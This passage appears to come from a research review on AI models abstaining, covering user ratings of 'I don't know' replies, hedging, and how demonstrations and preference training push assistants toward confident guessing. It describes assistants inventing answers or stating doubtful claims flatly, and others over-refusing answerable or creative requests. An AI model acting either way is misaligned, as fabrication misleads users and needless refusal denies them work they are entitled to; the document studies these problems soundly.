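| 1880–1970 | over 99% | 85% |

The student says "in the 1930s". For the flatmate, 1925–1954 is too doubtful and 1880–1970 is too wide, so the flatmate should say "I don't know." If a quiz required an answer, Ackerman and Goldsmith would expect the flatmate to say something like 1925–1954, despite being only 60% sure.

Both people would reply differently in other circumstances, even if they knew no more or less than they do now. If the friend were about to bet money on the answer, the student might want to be 95% sure and widen her range to 1925–1954. If the friend needed the exact year, the student would have to say she didn't know. If the friend only wanted to know whether the film was more than 50 years old, even the flatmate could say yes.

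Ackerman and Goldsmith gave 24 students 40 questions with numerical answers, half moderately hard and half very hard. They told the students to be as helpful as possible to a friend. The students could answer with intervals as wide as they liked, but they could not say "don't know".

If the students had cared only about being right, they could have widened their answers to the very hard questions until they were as sure of them as of the moderately hard ones. Instead, their confidence averaged 60% on the very hard questions and 71% on the moderately hard ones. They were overconfident on both, since only 37% and 63% of their answers were right. But they also knowingly gave answers they doubted. By one estimate of each student's own confidence criterion, 45% of answers to the very hard questions fell below it, against 27% for the moderately hard ones.

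Perhaps the students thought a low confidence rating excused a risky answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith checked this by repeating the experiment with a new group, who weren't asked for ratings alongside their chosen answers. Their intervals were about as wide as the first group's, so the ratings had not made the first group bolder. In another experiment, students first read short texts containing the answers to half of the questions. They then gave fewer low-confidence answers to those questions, which supports the idea that lack of knowledge had caused the conflict.

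### What changes when people may say "don't know"

In a further experiment, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave a new group of students a "don't know" button. These students knew about as much as the first group, since both groups got 25% of the very hard questions right when everyone had to answer at a fixed precision. When the new students could use the button, they pressed it for about 38% of all questions and 45% of the very hard ones. The share of answers below the students' own confidence criterion fell from about 35% to 17%.

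The answers students still gave were hardly more accurate. On the very hard questions, 39% were right, compared with 37% in the group without the button. Going by these averages, permission to say "don't know" reduced wrong answers from about 63 per 100 very hard questions to 34, but it also reduced right answers from 37 to about 21. The students were poor at telling which of their answers to hard questions were wrong, much as they were with the capital of Australia.

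Some students kept giving answers they doubted even though they could have pressed the button. This may be partly due to errors in estimating their criteria. Ackerman and Goldsmith also suspect that people feel they can admit ignorance only so often before it becomes embarrassing, though their experiment didn't test this. If they are right, someone who knows very little about a subject may lower their standards as the questions go on.

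A low rate of "don't know" is therefore weak evidence that someone knows the answers, because the rate also depends on the stakes, on whether the person is allowed to decline, and on how precise an answer has to be. Before comparing how often two assistants abstain, a researcher should likewise check whether both had the same instructions about errors and declining, and whether a rough answer such as "in the 1930s" would have counted.

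## How users rate an assistant that does not answer

Researchers measure users' reactions to "I don't know" in several ways, and the results can conflict. Satisfaction is how pleased a user is with a reply. Trust covers what the user believes about the assistant and whether they want to keep using it. Reliance is what the user does with its answers, such as accepting them without checking. Decision quality is whether the user ends up with a right answer or a good choice. Users may be satisfied with a reply that misleads them, while a reply that annoys them may lead them to find the right answer elsewhere.

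Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, and developers can use them as rewards during training. If users rate a false answer higher than an honest "I don't know", training on those ratings rewards the assistant for guessing.

### Correct answers, false answers and non-answers

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of reply in one experiment. In February 2026, the researchers recruited 599 adults in the United States and showed each of them 18 questions with replies, on general subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies appeared on screen as if an assistant were typing them, but the researchers had generated them months earlier with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

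For every question, the researchers prepared a correct answer and a false one in a similar format. One question was whether lawyers in the United States can lie for a client. The correct answer was that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the false one was that lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

In one of the five groups, the assistant answered all 18 questions, nine correctly and nine falsely. It declined 2 questions in two of the groups and 4 in the other two, and its remaining answers were again half correct and half false. When it declined, it wrote "I'm unable to answer that question" or almost the same words. In one group of each pair, it also explained that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

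Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The averages were as follows.

| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Declines 2 of 18, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Declines 2 of 18, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Declines 4 of 18, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Declines 4 of 18, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

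Participants preferred correct answers to false ones, but they preferred false answers to non-answers by a wider margin, between 1.1 and 1.8 points. They rated the accuracy of the correct answers at about 3.9 and that of the false ones at about 3.1, again on a five-point scale.

When non-answers were rare, giving a reason for them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were more frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The reasons may have lost their effect through repetition, since participants in the frequent group saw each of the two stock phrases twice. The reasons did not work by making the assistant seem more confident, because participants' estimates of its confidence hardly changed.

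Even the frequent group saw only four non-answers, so this experiment can't show how users would feel after an hour with an assistant that declines far more often, as some models do. In a test that Nahar and colleagues cite, a version of Llama 3.1 declined 57% of the questions it could have answered.

### One bad reply and the whole assistant

At the end, participants rated the assistant as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. Although people disliked the individual non-answers, the five groups did not differ significantly in these overall judgments, at least after a session of about 17 minutes.

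A developer could therefore reach different conclusions from the same users depending on when it asks for ratings. If users rated each reply, non-answers would score much lower, while a single rating at the end might not reflect them. Averaging satisfaction over all 18 replies gives a result in between. The group that saw two explained non-answers averaged 3.21 and the group whose assistant always answered averaged 3.38, a difference that was only just significant.

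Participants also favoured honesty when asked about it in general. They gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that it is more ethical for AI to decline than to risk giving false information, and 3.7 to one about feeling reassured when AI admits its limits instead of guessing. (This assumes that the published averages were calculated before the researchers reversed the scale for these items, which seems likely.) The statement that some answer is better than none averaged 3.0, the middle of the scale. People who believe an assistant should admit ignorance can still be disappointed when it does.

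### People who like definite answers

In psychology, a person's need for cognitive closure is how strongly they prefer a definite answer to uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain." They expected people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with non-answers, but people with high and low scores alike were about 1.9 points less satisfied with non-answers than with answers.

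The trait did affect people's overall ratings of the assistant. People who scored one standard deviation above average on the trait rated the assistant that always answered 0.41 points higher than the ones that sometimes declined. People one standard deviation below average rated the assistant that always answered slightly lower than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

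People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need. The difference is modest, but it is a problem for developers who want to give users what they like, because the people who most favour an assistant that always answers are somewhat less likely to notice when it's wrong.

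### What the experiment can't settle

The researchers paid everyone who completed the study properly the same $2.94, whatever ratings they gave, and nobody had to act on an answer. A participant who would never consult a lawyer about the matter, for example, lost nothing by liking the false answer about lawyers. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested became more cautious when the penalty for their own errors was higher, and users might likewise value a non-answer more if a wrong answer could cost them money or make them ill.

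The researchers also chose questions with known answers and avoided obscure topics. The assistant answered each question for some participants and not for others, so whether it answered didn't depend on how hard the question was. Someone who already knows that lawyers can't lie for their clients has good reason to think less of an assistant that can't say so. An honest non-answer makes most sense for a question like the one about PGGB, where it would surprise a user less. The low ratings may partly be a fair response to an assistant that declines to answer too often.

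When no reason was given, participants could have taken "I'm unable to answer that question" for a safety refusal, especially on a question about lying. The versions with a reason are closer to an honest non-answer, so their ratings (1.91 and 1.41) are better estimates of how people rate one than the ratings without a reason (1.23 and 1.24). Both are still well below the ratings for false answers. The survey asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer" even though the AI hadn't given one, which may have lowered all four ratings.

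Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred false answers to non-answers despite rating them as less accurate. But the false answers' average accuracy rating of 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants evidently found many of them plausible. It is reasonable to prefer an answer that is probably right over no answer. It would be more troubling if people were satisfied with answers they were sure were false, but the averages don't show that.

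The researchers also found no sign that people trusted an assistant's answers more when it sometimes declined, though they had wondered whether declining would make it seem more careful. Participants rated the answers it did give no more accurate than those of the assistant that always answered, and did not think it was more confident in them.

The result shows that declining to answer doesn't by itself earn an assistant credibility. The participants were right not to give credit for it here, because half of the answers were false in every group, so the assistants that declined were no more reliable when they did answer. The experiment didn't test whether users would notice if an assistant declined mostly when it was about to be wrong. To notice this, they might need to learn afterwards which answers had been correct.

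Giving non-answers only in place of false answers would not have closed the gap in satisfaction, however. The group with two explained non-answers would then have seen nine correct answers and seven false ones. If the ratings for each kind of reply had stayed the same, its average satisfaction would have been about 3.26, still below the 3.38 of the group whose assistant always answered, sometimes falsely.

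### Bare denials and safety refusals

The form of a non-answer also mattered in other studies. Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several styles of declining a request. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which reviews research on how assistants decline, users often found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than denials that gave information or redirected them. This fits the effect of giving reasons for rare non-answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. It also gives some support to telling users where else to look, as Brenda did when she said the fax number was on the machine.

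Other researchers have studied safety refusals, with mostly discouraging results. Nahar and colleagues report that Pasch found users judged refusals on ethical grounds much more harshly than ordinary replies. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people rated even a refusal with an explanation well below full compliance, but preferred a reply that gave safe general information and left out the harmful details to a flat refusal.

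These penalties may not apply when an assistant honestly says it doesn't know. A user who gets a safety refusal may believe that the assistant is withholding the answer, and may feel accused of wanting to do harm. Saying "I don't know" implies nothing about the user's motives.

The two kinds of refusal also differ in what the user misses. In a study of safety refusals, the alternative is often an answer that does what the user asked. When an assistant doesn't know, the alternative may be a false answer, so the user loses much less by not getting it. Researchers who pool both kinds of refusal could overestimate how much people dislike being told "I don't know."

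### When doubt lowers trust and improves decisions

A hedge gives the user an answer with a warning. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured how such warnings affect trust, reliance and decision quality in a single experiment. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, and let them use any resources, including web searches.

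Three of the four groups also saw a reply from an AI search engine. The researchers took these replies, four correct and four wrong, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. One group saw the replies without hedges. In the other two, half of the replies, chosen at random whether correct or wrong, opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The fourth group had no AI.

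| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI and more likely to get the right answer. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly.

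On the two measures of trust, participants thought the AI with first-person hedges was about as trustworthy as the one without hedges, but they were less keen to use it. One said it was hard to trust because it was "very non-committal". The hedged version helped participants get more answers right, but a developer who chose between the versions by asking which one people wanted to use would have rejected it.

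Of the participants who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure", 21% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges such as "It's not clear". People who saw general hedges more often blamed the question, or unreliable and conflicting information. General hedges can sound like statements about medicine rather than about the assistant, which may be why only the first-person hedges made people less willing to use the AI.

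A few participants suspected other motives for hedging, such as avoiding liability or seeming more human. A user who attributes every hedge to legal caution has no reason to check hedged answers.

The gain in correct answers came mainly from questions the AI got wrong. In the group with first-person hedges, people answered 52% of these correctly when the AI hedged and 44% when it didn't. When the AI was right, hedging lowered the share slightly, from 92% to 89%. These hedges identified wrong replies no better than chance, and an assistant that hedged mostly when it was wrong would presumably help people more.

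### What a non-answer might do for the same users

The group without AI in Kim and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how well people do when left to find an answer themselves, though the study didn't test an assistant that declined to answer. On questions the AI got wrong, this group was right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw the AI's unhedged answer. On questions the AI got right, the figures were 78% and 89%.

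A wrong answer therefore lowered users' chance of being correct by about 32 percentage points, while a correct one raised it by only about 11. If those effects held for other questions, seeing an answer with probability *p* of being right would change that chance by 11*p* − 32(1 − *p*) points. This is positive only when *p* is above about 75%, so an assistant would have to be at least that likely to be right before answering would help its users.

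The figure is only an illustration. It is based on four questions of each kind, and the questions the AI got wrong may have differed from the rest in other ways. People in the group without AI did not know that an assistant existed, so they could not be annoyed at it for not answering. Most importantly, they could use the web, and 93% said they did. The correctness threshold would be lower for someone who has no other source and would have to guess.

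Users also do not necessarily lose time when an assistant declines to answer, because reading and checking an answer can take longer than searching for one. People without the AI took about 1.6 minutes per question, while those who saw unhedged replies took 2.1.

Kim and colleagues note that their AI was wrong and hesitant unusually often. They also excluded 252 of 656 responses for poor quality, under rules set in advance. Their analysis separating right answers from wrong ones was exploratory. The experiment is stronger evidence that satisfaction and decision quality can diverge than for any particular threshold.

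### How much doubt people hear

The effect of a hedge depends on its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when the answers began with different phrases. People relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

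In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges had a much smaller effect, lowering agreement with a reply from about 80% to 73%. The hedges came before a detailed reply with links, which may have reassured people. Agreement also includes cases where someone looked up the question and reached the same answer as the AI.

An answer that begins "I'm not sure, maybe it's" seems to work almost like a non-answer, since people hardly ever relied on what followed. But it at least gives the user a name or number to look up.

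By contrast, Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was wrong (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They also found that tools for checking the information made users more sceptical. A warm, fluent assistant may need a clearer warning to make users equally doubtful.

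People may also accept an invented answer when they have little way to tell that it is wrong. In a study that Nahar and colleagues describe, a character played by AI made up answers to 52% of the unanswerable questions it got, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

### Human advisers who admit uncertainty

Nahar and colleagues cite 2018 work by Gaertig and Simmons in which people did not necessarily react badly when a human adviser communicated uncertainty. In other research they cite, varying confidence from one prediction to the next could make an adviser seem more expert. For example, a doctor who is sure about one diagnosis and unsure about another seems to have looked at each case.

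These results are compatible with the poor ratings for non-answers, because an uncertain adviser still gives advice. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% admits uncertainty but gives people information they can use to plan, whereas "I'm unable to answer that question" does not. People may mind going without information more than hearing that it is uncertain.

People also respond differently to different hedges. In marketing research by Oba and Berger, which Kim and colleagues used to design their replies, advice was more persuasive with "probably" than with "possibly", and with "I feel like" than with "It feels like". The first person strengthened a favourable message there and a warning in the medical experiment, so an assistant that says "I'm sure" when it shouldn't could do more harm than one that makes the same claim impersonally.

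### Taking advice from an assistant that sometimes has none

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to an assistant's advice after it has declined to advise them earlier. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each one, they picked an option, saw a message from the AI, and could then change their choice. Each problem had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones, and nobody learned during the experiment whether they had chosen well.

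The AI gave one group advice every time, while the other group saw "No advice available" on two problems in the middle of the session. On the last two problems, the AI recommended a good option to everyone, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

The result depended on how people rated their own financial skills, so an average over all users would have hidden most of the effect. Among the top 30%, whom the researchers call experts, the share of final recommendations that led to a switch rose from 38% if the AI had always given advice to 53% if it had sometimes declined. Among everyone else, the share fell from 73% to 68%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

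Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' reaction to the effort of weighing each recommendation against their own opinion. Experts have less to weigh when the AI sometimes gives no recommendation. The paper cites an earlier field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using an AI's recommendations because reconciling them with their own judgement was too tiring.

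However, the groups differed in more than whether they got advice. On the two problems where one group got none, the AI told the other group to choose the alternative good option, even if they had already picked a good one. This might have irritated self-confident participants, which could have made them less receptive later. If so, the experiment is better evidence of the benefits of leaving out pointless advice than of the benefits of admitting ignorance.

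Abstaining raised acceptance among some users here, but it did not raise perceived accuracy in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. One likely reason is that Wolczynski and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI would give a recommendation when it judged its input to be beneficial, and checked that they had understood. Participants in the other experiment had no such explanation and could easily have taken a non-answer for a failure.

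Users may therefore think better of non-answers when they understand the assistant's policy for declining than when it gives a reason each time. But the description of that policy has to be true. In this experiment the AI declined at random, and experts accepted more of its later advice even though it was no more selective than before. This did no harm because all of the advice was sound. But a company could use the same description to win undeserved trust for an assistant that declines a few questions at random and guesses at the rest.

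### Evidence from longer use

All of these experiments lasted a single session. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) followed an assistant in real use for five months. AVA answers questions about development policy from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports and links each claim to a page. When the reports don't support an answer, it says "I don't know", briefly explains why and suggests ways to rephrase the question.

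More than 2,200 people in 116 countries signed up for AVA, most of them from outside the World Bank. Karnatak and colleagues interviewed 20 users and found that when AVA explained why it did not answer, this helped people understand what it covered. They also estimated from users' survey responses that people who kept using AVA saved 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week.

This shows that an assistant can say "I don't know" and still be useful to professionals, but not that they valued it for doing so. Every user also got the page references, and Karnatak and colleagues had no version that guessed to compare it with. Users sent 3,797 queries, fewer than two for each person who registered. People who found the non-answers frustrating may simply have stopped using AVA, in which case the opinions of those who stayed would make it seem better liked than it was.

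AVA's non-answers are also easier to interpret than those of a general assistant, whose sources have no visible limit. A user who knows that AVA draws only on World Bank reports can take "I don't know" to mean that the reports don't cover the question, and look elsewhere.

A developer could test whether people come to appreciate honest non-answers by randomly giving regular users either an assistant that declines when it is likely to be wrong or one that guesses, then following both groups for several months. The developer would need to record how often users acted on false answers as well as how they rated the replies, because ratings alone would miss errors that users never discovered.

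## How demonstrations and preference ratings train assistants to answer

Developers usually train an assistant on demonstrations before they collect any ratings. Whoever writes a demonstration knows the answer or looks it up, but can't see whether the model has learned the same fact. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that demonstrations containing facts the model hasn't learned teach it to make things up.

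The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported two of Schulman's examples. In one demonstration, the question is what genre *Star Wars* belongs to, and the answer is "Sci-Fi". If the pretraining text included this fact, the model learns to report what it has stored. In another, the question is the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model learns to answer even when it has no stored answer. Both answers are correct, so checking the demonstrations for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

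*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) argues that the harm comes from generalising, which is the purpose of demonstrations. A model trained on the answer "Solo" learns more generally to produce a plausible title. Merely memorising that answer would do little harm.

The mismatch can also have the opposite effect. Developers often train a small model on replies written by a larger one, and Goldberg pointed out that the small model then copies the larger one's non-answers too. If the larger model lacks a fact that the small one has learned, its "I don't know" trains the small model to withhold that fact.

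Readers disputed this beneath the essay. One argued that training which changes all of a model's weights would simply add the film to its knowledge. Another cited OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models trained on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the original model and the versions trained further on ratings. But that paper counted hallucinations in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts, while Goldberg's argument concerns questions a model must answer from memory.

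### What models learn from unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question many times, preceded by varying example questions, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

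The copies learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts had done almost no damage, because the model had not yet learned most of them. With longer training, accuracy fell steadily. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. A model that has fully learned a set of known facts should score about 44%, and one that has fully learned an even mixture of known and unknown facts should score about 36%. In the most extreme case, a copy trained at length on only unknown facts correctly answered just 56% of the questions that the original model had reliably answered, compared with 98% for a copy trained on reliably known facts.

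This differs from what Schulman described, because the model lost facts it once had. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause by teaching a model the locations of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which the researchers placed in Greece. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were learning a general habit of giving unfounded answers, both kinds of name should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 percentage points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes.

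Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues had reported a related effect, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

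Interference may well explain most of the lost knowledge. But Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model had answered that question correctly before. Schulman's argument is about questions the model may never have been able to answer correctly, such as one about PGGB.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examined them directly. They sampled 12 answers from Llama 2 7B for each trivia question and used the number of wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained three versions of the model:

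- The first learned the correct answer to every question. On new unfamiliar questions, it mostly gave wrong answers.
- The second learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and correct answers for the rest. It increasingly said "I don't know" as new questions became less familiar.
- The third learned just as many "I don't know" replies, but the researchers assigned them to questions at random. It said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

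Kang and colleagues argue that a model that can't derive the answer to an unfamiliar question can still improve its training score by learning what sort of reply such questions get. They call this an intelligent "blind guess". In a multiple-choice experiment, they made B or C the right answer to every unfamiliar training question. The model then tended to answer B or C on new unfamiliar questions, although the answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly across all four letters.

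The third version supports Goldberg's worry about withheld facts. If a developer adds "I don't know" to the demonstrations without finding out what the model knows, the model will learn to use the phrase without learning when it applies.

Later training can also remove an assistant's habit of abstaining. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) took two assistants that admitted ignorance appropriately and trained them on new facts until they could reproduce nearly all of them. Before this training, one assistant was asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, and it replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. Afterward it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." Farrell, a cardinal, had announced the death of Pope Francis. On a set of unanswerable questions, human judges found no appropriate admissions of ignorance from either assistant after ordinary training.

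Every training example in that experiment was new to the model and also had an answer, so the result can't show whether the new material or the constant answering caused the loss. But the loss is avoidable. Shen and colleagues updated only a small part of each model and kept its behaviour steady on copies of the questions with made-up names. Both assistants then admitted ignorance on at least 95% of the unanswerable questions and still learned the new facts.

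### Matching demonstrations to the model

Trivia sets are much tidier than the demonstrations developers use. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) worked with 3,468 opening exchanges from a public collection of crowd-written conversations. They used GPT-5-mini to split each answer into claims and write five questions about each factual claim. Qwen 3 4B, a small model that had only been pretrained, answered each question twice. The researchers kept a claim if the answers to at least two questions supported it and the answers to no more than two contradicted it.

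About 79% of the factual claims in these demonstrations passed, so roughly a fifth were beyond what the model could reliably recall. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answers without the failed claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. The first declined 4 requests, and sources supported 36% of its claims. The second declined 252, and sources supported 56% of its claims, but it made about half as many true claims (2,561 compared with 5,061).

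The rewritten set had more refusals and fewer facts that were new to the model, and either difference could explain the change. To test the two separately, Becker and colleagues trained three more copies on the same requests with the same 302 refusals, varying only the share of factual claims that were new to the model.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined (of 500) | Claims supported |
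|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three copies were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first declined often. This fits Kang and colleagues' account. If the other demonstrations contain many facts the model doesn't know, unfamiliarity no longer predicts a refusal. The experiment used one small model, and the answers with more unknown facts also contained fewer claims overall, a difference the researchers could not remove.

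Matching also increased over-abstention. On questions about invented concepts mixed with real ones, the model trained on rewritten answers declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, up from 44%, but the share of its refusals that were warranted fell from 79% to 71%. In an instruction-following test, it also refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing.

Becker and colleagues found no improvement from a simpler fix, training the model on its own answers, with 34% of claims supported in the biographies. The fix would presumably limit the training data to information the model had already learned. But these answers include claims the model made up, so training on them reinforces that making things up is acceptable.

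### How comparisons become rewards

Once an assistant can imitate demonstrations, developers train it on people's preferences. People find it easier to compare two open-ended replies than to score one, which is the reason EPFL's *ee 628 Lecture 05 Alignment* (2025), a set of university slides, gives for training reward models on comparisons. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a reward *r* and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference:

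P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal rewards imply that raters will prefer each reply half the time. If raters prefer reply A to reply B in a share *P* of comparisons, the best-fitting difference between their rewards is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), so a reply that wins three times in four gets a reward about 1.1 higher than the other.

Suppose raters compare a confident guess with an honest "I don't know". The guess is right with probability *p*, and a rater notices a wrong guess with probability *d*. To be generous to the non-answer, suppose raters prefer it every time they notice an error, and prefer the guess otherwise. The guess then wins with probability

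1 − (1 − *p*)*d*

In a made-up example where the guess is right 20% of the time and raters notice 30% of errors, the guess wins 76% of comparisons and earns a reward about 1.15 higher than the non-answer. It wins because raters miss most of the errors, not because they dislike "I don't know". The non-answer wins more often only if raters notice more than 62.5% of the errors.

Real raters may also dislike non-answers. Suppose they still choose the guess in a quarter of the cases where they know it is wrong.

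| | Raters notice 30% of errors | Raters notice every error |
|---|---|---|
| Never prefer a known error | Guess wins 76% (reward gap +1.15) | Guess wins 20% (−1.39) |
| Prefer a known error a quarter of the time | Guess wins 82% (+1.52) | Guess wins 40% (−0.41) |

With these numbers, better checking reverses the gap, while changing the raters' taste only narrows it. Checking would not be enough if raters disliked "I don't know" much more strongly. If they chose a guess they knew was wrong half of the time, the guess would win 60% of comparisons even if they noticed every error.

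Even if raters caught every error, a comparison would record which reply won but not by how much, a weakness that Schulman also pointed out, according to The Decoder. A guess that is right more than half the time would therefore always win more comparisons than it loses, however bad its errors are. If raters noticed both errors equally often, training would penalize an invented weight limit for an elevator no more than an invented acronym.

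Training can also exaggerate what raters prefer. Developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting from its starting behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of guessing by e^(gap/β). With the gap of 1.15, an assistant that starts out guessing half the time would end up guessing 76% of the time if β is 1, 91% if β is 0.5, and more than 99.99% if β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore makes the assistant guess almost every time, even though a quarter of comparisons went against guessing.

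The example assumes that the reward model gives right and wrong guesses the same reward. This is realistic for obscure questions, because a reward model is itself a language model with gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, the reward model rated new unfamiliar answers as correct whether or not they were. When all were wrong, it rated new ones as wrong. The rater and the reward model can therefore both miss the same error.

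### Penalties for sounding unsure

Most research on this bias concerns hedges rather than outright non-answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined how a reward model scores such phrases. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with a phrase of certainty 0.82, and statements with a phrase of doubt −1.86. If two replies' scores differed by as much as the averages for plain and doubtful statements, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

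The same researchers looked at the human choices used to train such models. Raters marked down phrases of doubt and slightly preferred plain text to phrases of certainty. That would push an assistant towards stating things flatly, which is how DeepSeek, Claude and ChatGPT all presented their expansions of the abbreviation PGGB.

Confident wording can also make raters miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive a model's replies were and found that this skewed how many factual errors people perceived. So in the worked example, *d* would vary with the reply's assertiveness. If a more assertive guess lowered *d* from 30% to 20%, raters would prefer the guess in 84% of comparisons, and its reward advantage would grow from 1.15 to about 1.66.

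Reward models learn a similar preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that when Leng and colleagues attached numerical confidence ratings to otherwise identical replies, reward models gave higher scores to the replies with higher ratings.

The bias persists in recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, four at or near the top of a public ranking and one older. They took questions with known answers, on subjects including mathematics and general knowledge, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. A good reward model should prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, and either to a wrong answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models picked it less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

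The top-ranked model did especially badly on school mathematics. It rated a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs. When both answers were wrong, it rated the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time. The one exception to the overall pattern was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which rated hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

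Expressing doubt about simple arithmetic is a fault in an assistant, much like OpenAI's needless "If I remember correctly" before a well-known hash. But a wrong answer is worse, and these reward models often ranked the two the other way around.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining the reward models. They compared a model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. The penalty for hedging a correct answer fell to less than 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. In other tests, the corrected models gave hedged versions the higher score more often when they had ranked the answers wrongly than when they had ranked them correctly, as a developer would want. The researchers didn't train an assistant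 with the corrected scores, so their results don't show whether it would express doubt when it should.

Preference training also seems to discourage assistants from checking what the user means. People in conversation keep confirming that they understand each other, for example by asking what someone meant or acknowledging what they said. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024) found that language models do this less than people and tend to respond as if they have understood, and that training on current preference data made them do it even less. A rater who compares two single replies sees a clarifying question as a delay and doesn't see the better answer it might have led to. Developers can train assistants to ask clarifying questions, but they have to set up the comparison differently.

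### Preference training that made models more honest

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't itself favour guessing, so raters with other priorities can produce a different assistant. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rating guide that scores honesty from 1 to 5. A confident and entirely wrong reply gets 1, an unsure and entirely wrong one gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3, the same as a confident reply with minor errors. Raters who follow this guide can't let a dislike of non-answers decide the score, but they will still rate a false answer above a non-answer if they mistake the false answer for a true one.

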